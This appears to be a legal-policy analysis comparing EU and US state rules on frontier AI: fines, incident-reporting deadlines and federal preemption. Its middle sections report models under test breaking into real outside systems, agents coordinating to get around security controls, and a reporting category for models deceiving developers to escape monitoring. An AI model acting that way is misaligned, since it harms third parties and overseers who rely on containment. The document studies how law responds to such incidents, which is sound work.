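For the first year, the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. It can fine a provider that breaks its duties intentionally or negligently, or refuses to supply documents or access. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

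The percentage limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. That is roughly a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in any of the three US states.

To act against the developer that cut outside testing to four days, California's attorney general would only have to show that it had broken its promise, even if four days were enough. The European Commission would have to show that the developer's evaluation was inadequate under the Act, whatever it had promised. A company that faithfully followed an undemanding framework could therefore avoid California's charge of breaking a promise but still face Europe's charge of inadequate evaluation.

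### How quickly developers must report incidents

The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't give a number of days. The Code supplies four deadlines, which depend on the harm. They run from the time the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Event | EU Code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Not by itself | Not by itself |
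| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | 15 days if access to the weights leads to death or injury | 72 hours on the same condition |
| Death | 10 days | 15 days if it results from loss of control or access to the weights | 72 hours on the same condition |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days for bodily injury with the same causes | 72 hours for bodily injury with the same causes |
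| Model deceives its developer to escape controls, showing greater catastrophic risk | No separate deadline | 15 days, unless a test was designed to elicit the deception | 72 hours, with the same exception |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury from a critical incident | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |

The three states also require a report when a catastrophic risk causes harm. They define such a risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A power grid disruption could qualify.

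New York and Illinois set shorter reporting deadlines than Europe, but they define reportable incidents much more narrowly. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody is injured, a provider that follows the EU Code has five days to report the theft. New York, Illinois and California don't require a report unless the theft later leads to death, injury or a catastrophe, by which time the copies may have spread around the world. The first version of California's bill was broader, but the legislature limited some of its categories to events that actually cause harm.

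The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the critical incident. Illinois's 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, and New York uses a similar test. Under these rules, a company can't delay its report until it has finished investigating. European providers that follow the Code must also send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

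### When models under test broke into real systems

The incidents of summer 2026 show how these definitions work in practice. An unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in its September assessment that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models.

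#### Under the state laws

Only California's law was in force in 2026, and it probably didn't require most of these incidents to be reported. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining category, deception, requires a model to deceive its own developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. If that is right, the models attacked outsiders without deceiving Anthropic, and this category doesn't apply.

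The Hugging Face breach is a closer case. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), describes hundreds of agents that coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure. To meet the definition, California would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, not just that they got past a technical barrier. OpenAI could reply that the behavior occurred in an evaluation. But the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and a test of hacking skill isn't necessarily designed to do that.

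The compute threshold could also matter, because developers don't have to report incidents that involve models below it, however serious.

A company might still have to mention such events in its confidential summaries of risk from internal use. Those summaries could reach the state three months later, and they don't have to contain a full account of each incident. This is a serious gap in a law meant to give officials early evidence about dangerous models. California could close it by requiring a report whenever a frontier model gains unauthorized access to an outsider's system, whether or not anyone is hurt.

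#### Under European law

European law is more likely to cover the break-ins, because the Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately, with a five-day deadline. The main dispute is whether the Act applied to the tests, since it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this exclusion puts the tests outside the Commission's authority.

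The argument is strongest for a model that its developer had never offered in Europe and weaker for one already on the European market, because the exclusion covers only activity before a model enters that market. The exclusion exists partly because companies would find it hard to test anything if each failed experiment could lead to a fine.

The Commission has two arguments for applying the Act even to unreleased models. The first is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into a real company's computers is plainly operating outside the laboratory. Companies can answer that the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, not an accident caused by a faulty connection. The Commission's better argument is that the Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as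 well as its sale and use. Its guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the main pretraining run. On this view, a provider must address the risks of a dangerous model even before releasing it. But the guidelines only give the Commission's interpretation, and the Court of Justice would make the final decision.

Timing is another difficulty, because at least some of the break-ins happened before August 2, 2026. The duties already applied then, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. It would have a stronger case if it relied on later conduct, such as failing to report or to correct weak security after that date. It would also have to show intent or negligence. Accidentally connecting a test environment to the internet looks more like negligence than intent.

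By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. It plans to open formal investigations of both as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on December 4. Opening an investigation wouldn't mean that either company had broken the law. If the Commission goes ahead, it will have to take a position on the research exclusion, which will affect every developer that tests models for dangerous abilities before release.

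### Federal power without a frontier law

The United States has no federal statute that sets safety duties for frontier developers in general, but in June 2026 the government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. The voluntary framework under that month's executive order did not yet exist, and Anthropic had to comply whether or not it joined. Mythos 5 went offline until the government lifted the controls.

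This intervention was far stronger than anything in the state laws. California can seek up to $1 million after a developer breaks a rule, while the federal government cut off access to a model without having to show that its developer had broken a promise. The federal power is useful in an emergency because it doesn't depend on a compute threshold or completed tests, but this also makes its use hard for developers to predict. Under SB 53, developers have much clearer notice of their duties, but the state can't stop a dangerous release.

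### Who should write the rules

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Trump warned them against it in December 2025. The Justice Department has a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Moses lists California's among its targets. The administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to override a state law.

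#### The bills in Congress

The main proposal is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft of more than 250 pages. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says it would impose transparency requirements, override some state laws and expand the government's capacity for AI research and safety. Newsweek reports that it would block state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years after enactment. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026, and Cato expects it to become several bills.

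The effect on SB 53 would depend on the final wording. The duty to publish a framework on thresholds and testing looks like regulation of model development, while whistleblower protections might survive as employment law. Under its existing terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is also pending in Congress. If both houses don't pass it before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

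In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), who writes for Cato, expects many new members of Congress to want strict rules, but notes that the administration prefers light regulation and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Londono concludes that a modest bill has the best chance. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) also thinks the midterm elections could lead to a federal standard, but says they won't end the patchwork of state laws.

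#### One standard or several

The best argument for a single federal law is the cost of complying with many different state laws. In Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares this danger to the Rhine in medieval Germany, where merchants had to stop and pay repeated tolls. A developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state could in effect set the rules for all of them.

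So far, the frontier laws fit this description poorly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three statutes a de facto national standard because they are so similar. A developer can write one framework for all three and send its incident reports to three offices. Most of the extra work comes from registration, different deadlines and the Illinois audit. The argument will become stronger if California adopts shutdown powers and limits on self-improvement that other states don't share.

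Defenders of the state laws argue that waiting for Congress means having no rules. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he blamed federal inaction on politicians "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Daily Herald reported. Newsom presents California's proposals as a model for the country. Both governors want national rules, and Illinois has tried to influence their content by accepting compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only if that standard includes equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. Congress could still override the Illinois law with a weaker one, but until it did, a developer couldn't avoid the state's audit by complying with a weaker federal standard.

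The companies disagree more about who should write the rules and how strict they should be than about whether to have them. Anthropic supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while TechNet and two other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it, according to a committee analysis for the California Legislature (2025). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote in December 2026 that governments would need to define the "safe frontier" in law in 2027.

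OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework with severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and conditions on government purchases. A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that these requirements must be met in order and depend on earlier steps that the blueprint doesn't state. For example, auditors cannot compare two companies' risk reports until someone decides what the reports must measure. Congress would face the same problem if it enacted the blueprint. Illinois has until January 2028 to find auditors who can do the work.
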